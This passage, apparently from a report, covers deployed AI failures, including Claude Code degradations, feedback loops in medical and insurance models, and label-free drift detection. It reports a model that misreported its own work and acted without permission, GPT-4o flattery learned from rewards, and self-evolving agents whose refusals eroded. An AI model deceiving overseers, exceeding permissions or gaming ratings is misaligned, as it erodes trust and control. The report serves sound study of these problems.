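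The first two faults overlapped only from March 26 to April 7, and the third appeared six days after the second had ended. A user who returned to old sessions every morning could have run into all three, while one who had switched back to high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until April 16. The complaints therefore sounded like a general but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

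*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives later pointed to changes made to reduce delays and token use. This correctly explained the March 4 change, and it may have made the bug easier to overlook. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejects the charge that it was not open about the problems and points to its detailed report.

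Meanwhile, users had gathered their own evidence. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, with less reasoning. This fits the faults that Anthropic later confirmed. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47 percent drop in code quality. He also cites another firm, Veracode, whose figures are weaker evidence of a decline. Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52 percent of Veracode's tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1.

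Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. Anthropic says it never degrades its models on purpose. But less reasoning and shorter histories do save computing power, and Anthropic gives lower costs for users as one of its reasons, so the dispute is partly about whether it put users' savings or its own first.

### How much can user complaints show?

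Only the GPT-4o update changed the model's training. A company that ran all its tests only when it released a new model would have missed both of Anthropic's episodes.

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Reward signals in training | Routing and token selection | Default setting, conversation history, system prompt |
| First signs | Testers' unease before release | User complaints in early August | User complaints in early March |
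| Days from change to correction | About 5 | 8 to 42 | 4 to 34 |

OpenAI had one recent release to reverse, and anyone who chatted with the model could notice the flattery. The faults at Anthropic affected only some users some of the time, and the company had to work out which of many changes had caused them before it could fix them.

In all three cases, users helped to find faults that tests had missed, and Anthropic particularly credits those who sent specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. But users' approval had also pushed GPT-4o toward flattery and made its A/B test look good. Users click to rate a single answer, and one flattering answer can be pleasant, but the pattern becomes obvious and irritating over many conversations.

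Complaints can also be misleading, because even a good update causes some negative flips, and a developer can expect a few angry messages after every release. In the fall of 2025, many people complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had got worse. The company's usage figures showed no clear problem, but it assigned a team of engineers to investigate full time for a week. They linked reports to the hardware that had handled each conversation, moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers, and removed more than 60 software switches that could have affected the results.

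*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several problems but no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users were also running more sessions so long that the program had to replace the conversation with a summary, and performance fell each time it did so. Part of the decline was therefore real even though the model had not changed, and a developer who assumed that a recent update had caused the complaints would have looked in the wrong place.

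Users also have to notice an error before they can complain about it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a programmer notices bad answers in a conversation and can correct them, while in an automated process the damage may not appear until three tasks later. As people leave more work to run unattended, developers will probably hear about such failures later, or not at all.

A fault is much easier to trace if someone can count it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to check how often it mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about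 78 times the rate in other responses. One reward signal had favored answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also learned to mention goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a reward could spread other habits in the same way, including ones that can't be found by searching for a particular word.

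### Other developers and later cases

Instructions can cause much worse problems than a 3 percent drop in coding quality. On July 7, 2025, an update to software that feeds instructions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought back old instructions the developers had meant to retire, which changed how Grok interpreted posts on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. The Grok team blamed the update for the episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It then removed the old code and published the new system prompt so that outsiders could see later changes to it.

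By September 2026, users had complained about OpenAI's Astra model in Codex. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports three such faults that were present at the same time. Some "skills", which are reusable instructions, dated from earlier models and now either activated too often or kept the new model from checking its work. Instructions like these can become outdated when the model improves, even if nobody edits them. An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make the model stop early or answer old messages, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some servers were also misconfigured, and answers that passed through them were measurably worse.

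Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The second problem may be related to the improvement, since a model trained to give up less easily might also be less likely to stop and ask. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI measured deception mainly to track its progress, and a bad result would not necessarily have delayed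 a release.

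## What happens when a system learns from the results of its own decisions?

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' clicks, which were reactions to the chatbot's own answers. This kind of feedback loop can arise wherever a model's outputs affect the data its makers later use to train or judge it. Self-learning makes the loop faster, but a locked model can be part of one too, as when an insurer retrains its fraud model once a year on its own investigations.

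### Labels only for the chosen cases

The unchecked "legitimate" labels in an insurer's records are an example of the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) uses Dᵢ for the decision on case i and Yᵢ for the outcome, which is visible only if Dᵢ = 1. In the standard example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring, child welfare, credit and financial auditing among the fields with the same problem.

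A fraud model trained on such data can repeat its mistakes indefinitely. If it gives low scores to claims for staged accidents, nobody investigates them. They enter the next training set as legitimate claims, and the retrained model gives similar claims low scores again.

The loop can also distort where investigators look. Suppose an insurer covers a northern and a southern region with equal fraud rates, but for historical reasons conducts 60 percent of its 1,000 monthly investigations in the north.

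| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 600 | 400 |
| Frauds found | 60 | 40 |
| Frauds per investigation | 10% | 10% |

If the insurer divides next month's investigations in proportion to the frauds found, the north gets 600 again, and on average the imbalance persists. If the insurer instead sends everyone to the region with the higher count, the north gets all 1,000. Investigators then find 100 frauds in the north and none in the south, which seems to confirm the choice. Dividing frauds by investigations would show that the regions have the same fraud rate, but only while the south still gets some investigations.

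*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this problem for software that tells police where to patrol. It represents past crime records as balls in an urn, red for one district and black for the other. In this model, the police draw a ball each day, patrol the district of that color and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

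When the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the distribution is Beta(60, 40), which has an average of 60 percent. The share usually ends up between about 50 and 70 percent. More patrols do not help the police learn that the crime rates are equal.

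If the districts' crime rates differ even slightly, say 10 and 11 percent, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, though this can take a long time. If the 10 percent district starts with 60 balls and the 11 percent district with 40, the 11 percent district typically catches up only after about 7,000 crimes are on record. The effect was much faster in a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, where the gap was wider and old records gradually dropped out. One district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share rose to 100 percent. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

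Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to discoveries in places that get more patrols. In the insurance example, dividing each region's count by its share of investigations gives 60/0.6 = 100 and 40/0.4 = 100, so the regions look equal. This correction doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it assumes that investigators are equally good at finding fraud in both regions, and it can't produce an estimate for a region with no investigations.

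### When prevention works

A model can also damage its future training data by being useful. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a certain warning sign, and 300 of them would deteriorate without extra care. The model correctly estimates their risk at 30 percent. Staff give extra care to every patient with an estimated risk above 20 percent, which prevents 200 of the 300 cases.

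The hospital now records 100 deteriorations among 1,000 patients. A model retrained on that year's data estimates the risk at 10 percent and raises no alert, so the next year 300 patients deteriorate. Another retraining brings the alert back. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals". The pneumonia data described earlier had the same flaw, although in that case doctors, rather than a model, chose which patients got extra care.

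Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect with data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model to predict deaths using the first period. They then assumed that staff prevented some of the deaths the model correctly predicted in the next period, changed those patients' labels to "survived", and retrained the model, repeating these steps for each later period.

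Even when only 5 percent of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74, compared with a simulation in which nobody acted on the warnings. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of deaths, false alarms rose from 56 to 73 of every 100 survivors.

In the version of the study published in 2023, the retrained model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A model can also distort the data used to train a different model. When the researchers built a mortality model after a kidney injury model had been in use, the mortality model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury had also prevented some deaths.

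These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect 1 percent of the patients the model had correctly classified as safe, and that these patients would die. Successful prevention may therefore explain only part of the decline.

Evidence from a model in actual use suggests a milder effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned of deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, then used the results to simulate retraining. The best estimate for the hospital was about 10 percent. Each retraining would lower AUROC by less than 2 percent, although the losses would add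 up over time.

### Predictions that make themselves true

In these examples a prediction leads to treatment, so the predicted harm does not happen. A prediction can instead help cause the harm if a poor prognosis leads to less care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumors respond better to it.

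With invented numbers for 1,000 patients of each type, the result might look like this:

| | All patients treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 700 | 700 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 400 | 200 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 200 more patients to die within six months, and the model looks better than before. A policy that helps patients can also make the model look worse. If a hospital gives high-risk patients extra treatment and it works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUROC falls. If the hospital withdrew the model because of the lower AUROC, it would end a policy that saved lives.

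Calibration does not solve the problem. In a calibrated model, about 30 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, its use did not change treatment in a way that affected outcomes. An effective change in treatment alters the patients' risk, so the original predictions no longer match it.

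The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The study uses no patient data, so it shows that a model can look accurate and still be harmful, but not how common such models are.

### Retraining on the model's mistakes

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling error permanent. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that wrongly marks an intensive-care patient as dying. Staff switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital records a death, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction and becomes a training example for the next version.

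Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, and the model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who would live. If all 180 die as a result, the data will contain 280 deaths and no false alarms. This is the worst case, because it assumes that staff always follow the model and its errors are always fatal. Adam and colleagues assumed this in most of their simulations, which used about 31,000 intensive-care records and retrained the model each year until 2019.

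Some ordinary choices made the damage worse. With the alert threshold set for the best initial F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value), the model wrongly flagged 19 percent of survivors. A stricter threshold cut this to 9 percent and performed better over the long run. At a false alarm rate of 20 percent, a large neural network also deteriorated much more than logistic regression, because it was flexible enough to fit the false labels.

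Shadow running cannot reveal this problem before release, because staff do not see the outputs and cannot act on them. After release, performance measured against the recorded outcomes can appear to hold steady or even improve. The researchers also tried to identify the corrupted labels statistically, but on a set of credit data none of their methods did better than chance. On the hospital data, leaving out every patient the old model had flagged worked best.

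### A stable model need not be a good one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, offer a general theory of these loops. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. Here the distribution is D(θ), because it depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. For a loss ℓ, which measures the error on a case Z, the quantity that matters is the average loss on the cases the model itself brings about:

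PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

This is the performative risk. Retraining does something different. It finds the model that would have done best on data shaped by the previous version:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formula can also describe a bank with two groups of borrowers. Let X be +1 for the riskier group and −1 for the other. The model predicts a default risk of ½ + θX, and the true risk is

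½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the difference that exists without any model, and ε measures how strongly the predictions change the outcome, for example because the bank charges the riskier group more interest. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. If the bank starts with θ = 0 and keeps retraining, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and toward μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The stable model predicts that 75 percent of the riskier group will default, and 75 percent do, compared with 70 percent without the model's influence. Because the model is perfectly calibrated, the bank has no reason to suspect that the predictions caused some of the defaults.

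The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It predicts that 83 percent of the riskier group will default, but 77 percent do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because it widens the gap between the two groups' default rates, which makes defaults easier to predict. It is therefore optimal only in prediction error, and is even worse than the stable model for the riskier borrowers.

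Retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Thresholds can violate the second condition. In the hospital example, when the estimated risk falls from 21 to 19 percent, 1,000 patients lose treatment, and the model alternates forever between alert and no alert.

Even when retraining converges, the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that researchers often aim for stability anyway because it is easier to check and reaching it usually requires only repeated retraining.

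### Forgetting

A system that learns continuously can also lose earlier abilities because of what it learns later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) calls this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is substantial. Suppose an insurer updates its fraud model daily, and for three weeks after a hailstorm nearly all new claims are about dented cars. The updates adjust parameters that the model also uses for theft claims, and with no theft claims in the new data to correct those changes, the model can get worse at judging them. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* warns that forgetting could suddenly make a medical system perform poorly, and that continued learning could introduce dangerous associations like the asthma rule after the system has passed its tests.

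Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, give a formula for the damage from a small update of size η to a model that had fully adapted to its old tasks:

increase in loss on old tasks ≈ (η²/2) gᵀHg

The vector g is the direction in which the new task pushes the parameters, and the matrix H describes how quickly performance on old tasks worsens as the parameters move in each direction. A large update that changes only things the old tasks don't depend on may do no harm, even when a smaller update in a sensitive direction could do a lot. Developers can reduce forgetting by penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, but this slows learning.

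A system can also learn bad behavior from its users. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, Tay began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Newer systems can learn from use without changing the model's parameters. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, also relies on instructions, stored memories, reusable programs and code that controls the order of its steps. Developers call these parts the harness, and some let the agent rewrite them after each task.

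This improves performance on average. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) tested three such methods with the model Gemini 3.6 Flash on four sequences of changing tasks. By the end, the agents' success rates had risen by an average of 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the method. But the agents also forgot some of what they had learned. In one sequence, an agent first had to ask users for missing information, then faced tasks that included all the information and counted unnecessary questions as errors. With a method that rewrites the agent's instructions, success on the first kind of task rose from 53.8 to 69.3 percent, then fell to 56.3 percent after training on the second kind.

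Self-learning can also weaken an agent's safeguards. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied changes to an agent's parameters, memory, tools and workflow. Two of their experiments measured how often coding agents refused harmful requests:

| What the agent changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | After an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
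| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory agent had stored only strategies from ordinary programming tasks. To repair it, the researchers told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Models that trained on data they had generated also became less safe, usually by a little at each step.

Memory can cause a more abrupt change. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. It then associated refunds with good ratings, and its behavior on ten test questions suddenly deteriorated. The thumbs-up signal had a similar effect on GPT-4o, but in this simulation a single customer's rating was enough to cause the change.

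The results for tools are harder to interpret because Shao and colleagues did not compare them with results for agents that keep no tools. Agents created insecure tools or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of tests on average, and even the best model rejected only 7.28 percent of software projects with hidden malicious code. The figures mainly show that the models were poor at checking code. An explicit instruction to assess safety raised the best model's rejection rate to 69 percent.

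*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the cause of the decline in safety. The researchers let agents based on seven models store experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with equally long additional instructions, GPT-4o's rate was 38 percent, so the cause was the content of the memories, not the longer prompt. Memories of completed tasks seem to make an agent more likely to complete the next one, even if it is harmful. Storing examples of refusals helped, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests.

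Both safety studies used older models, and newer ones may resist the effect better. The remedies are also improving. When Yu and colleagues told an agent to preserve what had worked as it rewrote its workflow, it solved 52.8 percent of simple tasks, compared with 41.8 percent for an agent without that instruction. It also did better on complex tasks. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) gives every stored skill its own tests, based on past successes and failures, to catch edits that break something, though these tests protect only behavior that a person or the agent has thought to test.

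### How common is self-learning?

No one appears to have published a count of self-learning systems in medicine, insurance or lending. Indirect evidence suggests they are rare in medicine. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shih and colleagues, 2025) examined 390 studies of clinical AI. Only 9 percent of the studies mentioned plans for future updates of any kind, and 2 percent of the models had reached routine use, according to the summary, *AI/ML Model Updating for Patient Safety in Healthcare*. These are research studies rather than products on the market, so they are weak evidence of what hospitals buy.

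*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* describes IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease, as locked. Jenkins and colleagues found that continuously learning models were rare in 2021, and in 2025 *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* still presented continuous learning as an alternative to the usual practice. Locked models with occasional retraining are therefore probably the norm for high-stakes medical predictions.

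Locking a model prevents sudden forgetting, but it does not stop feedback loops. The radiotherapy model causes harm without being updated, and the fraud model and the hospital alert go wrong through ordinary yearly retraining. Agents with memory are a separate concern, because a company can introduce self-learning by turning on a memory feature while the underlying model stays locked.

### Cases the model does not influence

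The easiest precaution is to record what people did with each prediction. If a hospital knows which patients got extra care because of an alert, it can treat their outcomes separately when it retrains the model. Vaid and colleagues also recommend this, though in their simulations neither marking nor removing such patients fully repaired the model.

Removing patients creates problems of its own. Colacci and colleagues tested leaving out everyone who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have prevented the deterioration. This also removes patients whose alerts were false alarms. The remaining patients with alerts all deteriorated, so the new model may overestimate the risk for similar patients.

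A stronger remedy is to choose some cases at random. An insurer could investigate a random sample of the claims it would otherwise pay without question. In the invented test of 10,000 claims, the insurer found 60 frauds in 300 investigations and missed 40 among the other 9,700 claims. If it moves 50 of those investigations to randomly chosen unflagged claims, it misses up to 10 frauds it would have caught and finds an average of 0.2 others. It would need about five rounds of this to find one fraud that the model had missed.

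This trade can be worthwhile because the random sample is the only part of the data that can show what the model misses. Each randomly chosen claim represents 194 unflagged ones, so the insurer can estimate the total number of missed frauds, although a precise figure will take many rounds. The insurer could improve the trade by sampling more heavily among claims with middling scores and adjusting the weights to match.

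Much of the harm falls on other people. More than 99 percent of the customers in the random sample would be honest, and they would face questions and delayed payments despite giving no cause for suspicion. To learn whether it rejects good borrowers, a bank has to lend to some people it expects to default, which could leave them with debts they can't repay. A court would have to release defendants whom a judge would have detained.

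In medicine, random selection could mean hiding a warning from a patient who needs it. Adam and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which doctors record their own opinion on a few randomly chosen patients before seeing the model's prediction. Every patient still gets the benefit of the warning, and the hospital learns how much the model changes doctors' minds, though not what would have happened without treatment.

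To find that out, van Amsterdam and colleagues favor a cluster randomized trial, which gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares outcomes between their patients and those of the other caregivers. Such a trial is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the model helps. Once a trial has shown that the model saves lives, a hospital that keeps withholding it from some patients to get clean training data is harming them to benefit later patients.

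Continuous learning raises a similar question even if no one withholds anything, because the system uses each patient's treatment to gain knowledge for future patients. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified* argues that there is a strong case for treating this as medical research and the patients as research subjects. Hospitals would then need ethical review and consent, which they rarely seek for a software update.

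## Can failures be detected before the true outcomes are known?

Random checks and trials produce reliable labels, but an operator may have to wait months for them. Until then, it has only the model's inputs and outputs, which reveal some failures early but cannot reveal one kind at all.

### The limit on detection without labels

Suppose the mix of incoming cases, P(x), stays the same while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), changes. A locked model gives the same output for the same input, so the mix of outputs also stays the same. A check that uses only inputs and outputs is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the change. More data of this kind or a better algorithm would not help.

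Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and unlimited new inputs, one cannot in general work out a model's accuracy on the new cases without assuming enough about the shift to determine P(y|x). Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, but they can give different accuracy estimates for the same data.

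In an invented example, an insurer's fraud model flags every claim for a night-time accident. Ten percent of past claims were fraudulent. Night-time accidents accounted for 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 20 percent of the honest ones, so they made up 26 percent of all claims. A year later they make up 32 percent, and the insurer has no new labels.

| | Training data | Now, under covariate shift | Now, under label shift |
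|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time accidents among all claims | 26% | 32% | 32% |
| Fraud among all claims | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Fraud among flagged claims | 31% | 31% | 50% |
| Model's error rate | 20% | 24% | 20% |

The insurer cannot tell from its inputs which of the last two columns is true. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, and that each depends on assumptions its users may not have stated. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) concludes that, in practice, operators can detect changed inputs without labels but need labels to identify concept shift.

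### The population stability index

A common way to monitor inputs, long used in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a feature, or the model's score, into bins. For each bin, e is the share of cases in the training data and a is the share now:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

No term in the index can be negative, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. If a feature has two bins and the split moves from 50/50 to 60/40, the index is 0.1 × ln(1.2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. As a rule of thumb, analysts investigate values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major change. The split would have to reach about 66/34 for the index to exceed 0.1.

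The index can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the share of claims from young drivers rises from 20 to 40 percent, the index is about 0.20. But if the model is wrong on 5 percent of claims both from young drivers and from everyone else, its error rate has not changed.

The index can also miss a serious failure. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 claims come with detailed photographs of the damage, and the model clears them all. Of the 100 fraudulent claims, 20 have photographs, so the model can catch at most 80. Then 60 more fraudsters start sending fake photographs, and the model can catch at most 20. The share of claims with photographs has risen only from 50 to 50.6 percent, which gives an index of 0.0001. If 60 honest customers stop sending photographs at the same time, the index is exactly zero.

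A significance test is more sensitive because it accounts for the number of claims. With 100,000 claims, a rise from 50 to 50.6 percent is almost four standard errors, so the test would raise an alarm. It would also raise an alarm for every harmless change of that size, and a large insurer has many of those each month.

With small samples, the operator has to choose between fast and reliable detection, because larger batches take longer to collect. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares two monitoring tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on classifiers applied to a new collection of images. Larger batches generally improved detection, but by how much depended on the model, the method and the shift.

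### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually attaches a probability, called its confidence, to each answer. In a calibrated model, the average confidence equals the accuracy, so we can estimate accuracy without labeling any cases. If such a model answers 600 claims with 95 percent confidence and 400 with 80 percent, its expected accuracy is 89 percent.

However, the developers checked the calibration on old data. If the 400 claims are of an unfamiliar type and the model gets only half of them right, its true overall accuracy is 77 percent, but the estimate is still 89 percent. Garg and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on one source of data are usually not calibrated on a new one, so the estimate is least reliable after the data shifts, which is when the operator most needs it.

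Their own method, average thresholded confidence, does not need the probabilities to be correct. The developer uses labelled test data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases below it equals the model's error rate. Suppose the model gets 10 percent of test cases wrong, and 10 percent of test cases fall below a confidence of 0.7. If 18 percent of new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18 percent. In tests on images and text, including artificially damaged images and new subpopulations, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

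The method still fails if confidence stays high while errors increase. For example, the skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink might classify every lesion without ink as harmless with high confidence. Under pure concept shift, confidence does not change. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail on some shifts. They justify using the old threshold on new data mainly by its good results in their experiments.

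### D3M: disagreement among plausible models

Underspecification is normally a problem, but it can also serve as a warning. If several plausible models that did equally well on the test set start to disagree about new cases, those cases may lie outside what the models could learn from the training data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a three-stage method called D3M.

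- **Training.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores instead of one fixed set. Each sample from this distribution amounts to the predictions of a slightly different plausible model. The average prediction is the one people use.
- **Calibration.** The developers draw a batch of ordinary cases that they held back from training. They sample 5,000 sets of predictions, calculate how often each set differs from the average prediction, and record the highest rate. They repeat this 1,000 times to learn how much disagreement is normal.
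- **Deployment.** The operator does the same with a batch of new, unlabelled cases. If the highest disagreement rate is above, say, 90 percent of the values from calibration, D3M raises an alarm.

With batches of 50 patients, for example, the highest disagreement might be nine patients or fewer in 90 percent of the calibration batches. A new batch with a disagreement of 14 patients would trigger an alarm. The operator needs neither labels nor the original training data at this stage, which helps a hospital that may not keep old patient records on the device that runs the model.

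With the limit at 90 percent, about one in ten ordinary batches would trigger a false alarm. A hospital that checked one batch a day would get about three false alarms a month, so it would probably choose a stricter limit and accept slower detection.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealized version of D3M that searches all models with a low error rate instead of sampling some of them. They call a shift "deteriorating" if at least one of these plausible models disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old. For other shifts, the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level if the training set is large enough. D3M is likely to detect a deteriorating shift if there are enough new cases and the highest disagreement rate among plausible models is greater on the new data than on the old. The second condition may fail if the deployed model is poorly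 trained, because plausible models may already disagree with it very often on the old data. D3M is then hardly more likely to raise an alarm than on ordinary data, however many cases the operator collects.

Disagreement is not the same as error, and the proof that connects the two assumes no concept shift. It also requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's original error rate and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of cases can differ between the old and new data. No real shift can meet this condition, because the cases on which two models disagree are themselves a set of cases, so their probability can rise by at most κ. With κ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, disagreement would have to rise by at least 0.30, but it can rise by at most 0.10.

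The other half of the proof is correct. If there is no concept shift and the search includes the true rule, a fall in accuracy implies that some accurate model disagrees more with the deployed one. An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but it does not prove that accuracy has fallen.

The experiments used data on which accuracy is known to fall. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm, averaged over ten runs. Detectron, an older method, needs the original training data because it trains new models to disagree while the system is in use.

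| Change in the data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% |
| Newly collected photographs of the same ten classes | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

D3M's results also varied widely between runs. For 50 heart-disease patients, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a shortcoming. They chose the settings partly for a high detection rate, and counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10 percent on ordinary data. A hospital could also test for false alarms before release, but it could not tune the settings to a shift that has not happened yet.

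A larger test used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well on patients from later years, and D3M rightly raised few alarms. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Performance clearly fell, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change. On these data, D3M's advantage was that it raised fewer needless alarms.

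Two members of the team have since adapted the idea to models that take labelled examples, such as an insurer's past claims, as part of their input and classify new cases without being retrained. In *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), the monitor briefly trains part of such a model to change its answers on a new batch while still classifying some labelled old cases correctly. These two goals conflict on familiar data, so if the training easily achieves both, the new cases are probably unusual.

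On 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts, and it was much less likely to raise alarms on harmless ones. The proof that it works covers only extreme shifts, and the proof's main condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers estimated it. They also used known shifts to choose one setting for the main comparison, so their guarantee on false alarms does not apply to those results.

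### Tests that allow continuous checking

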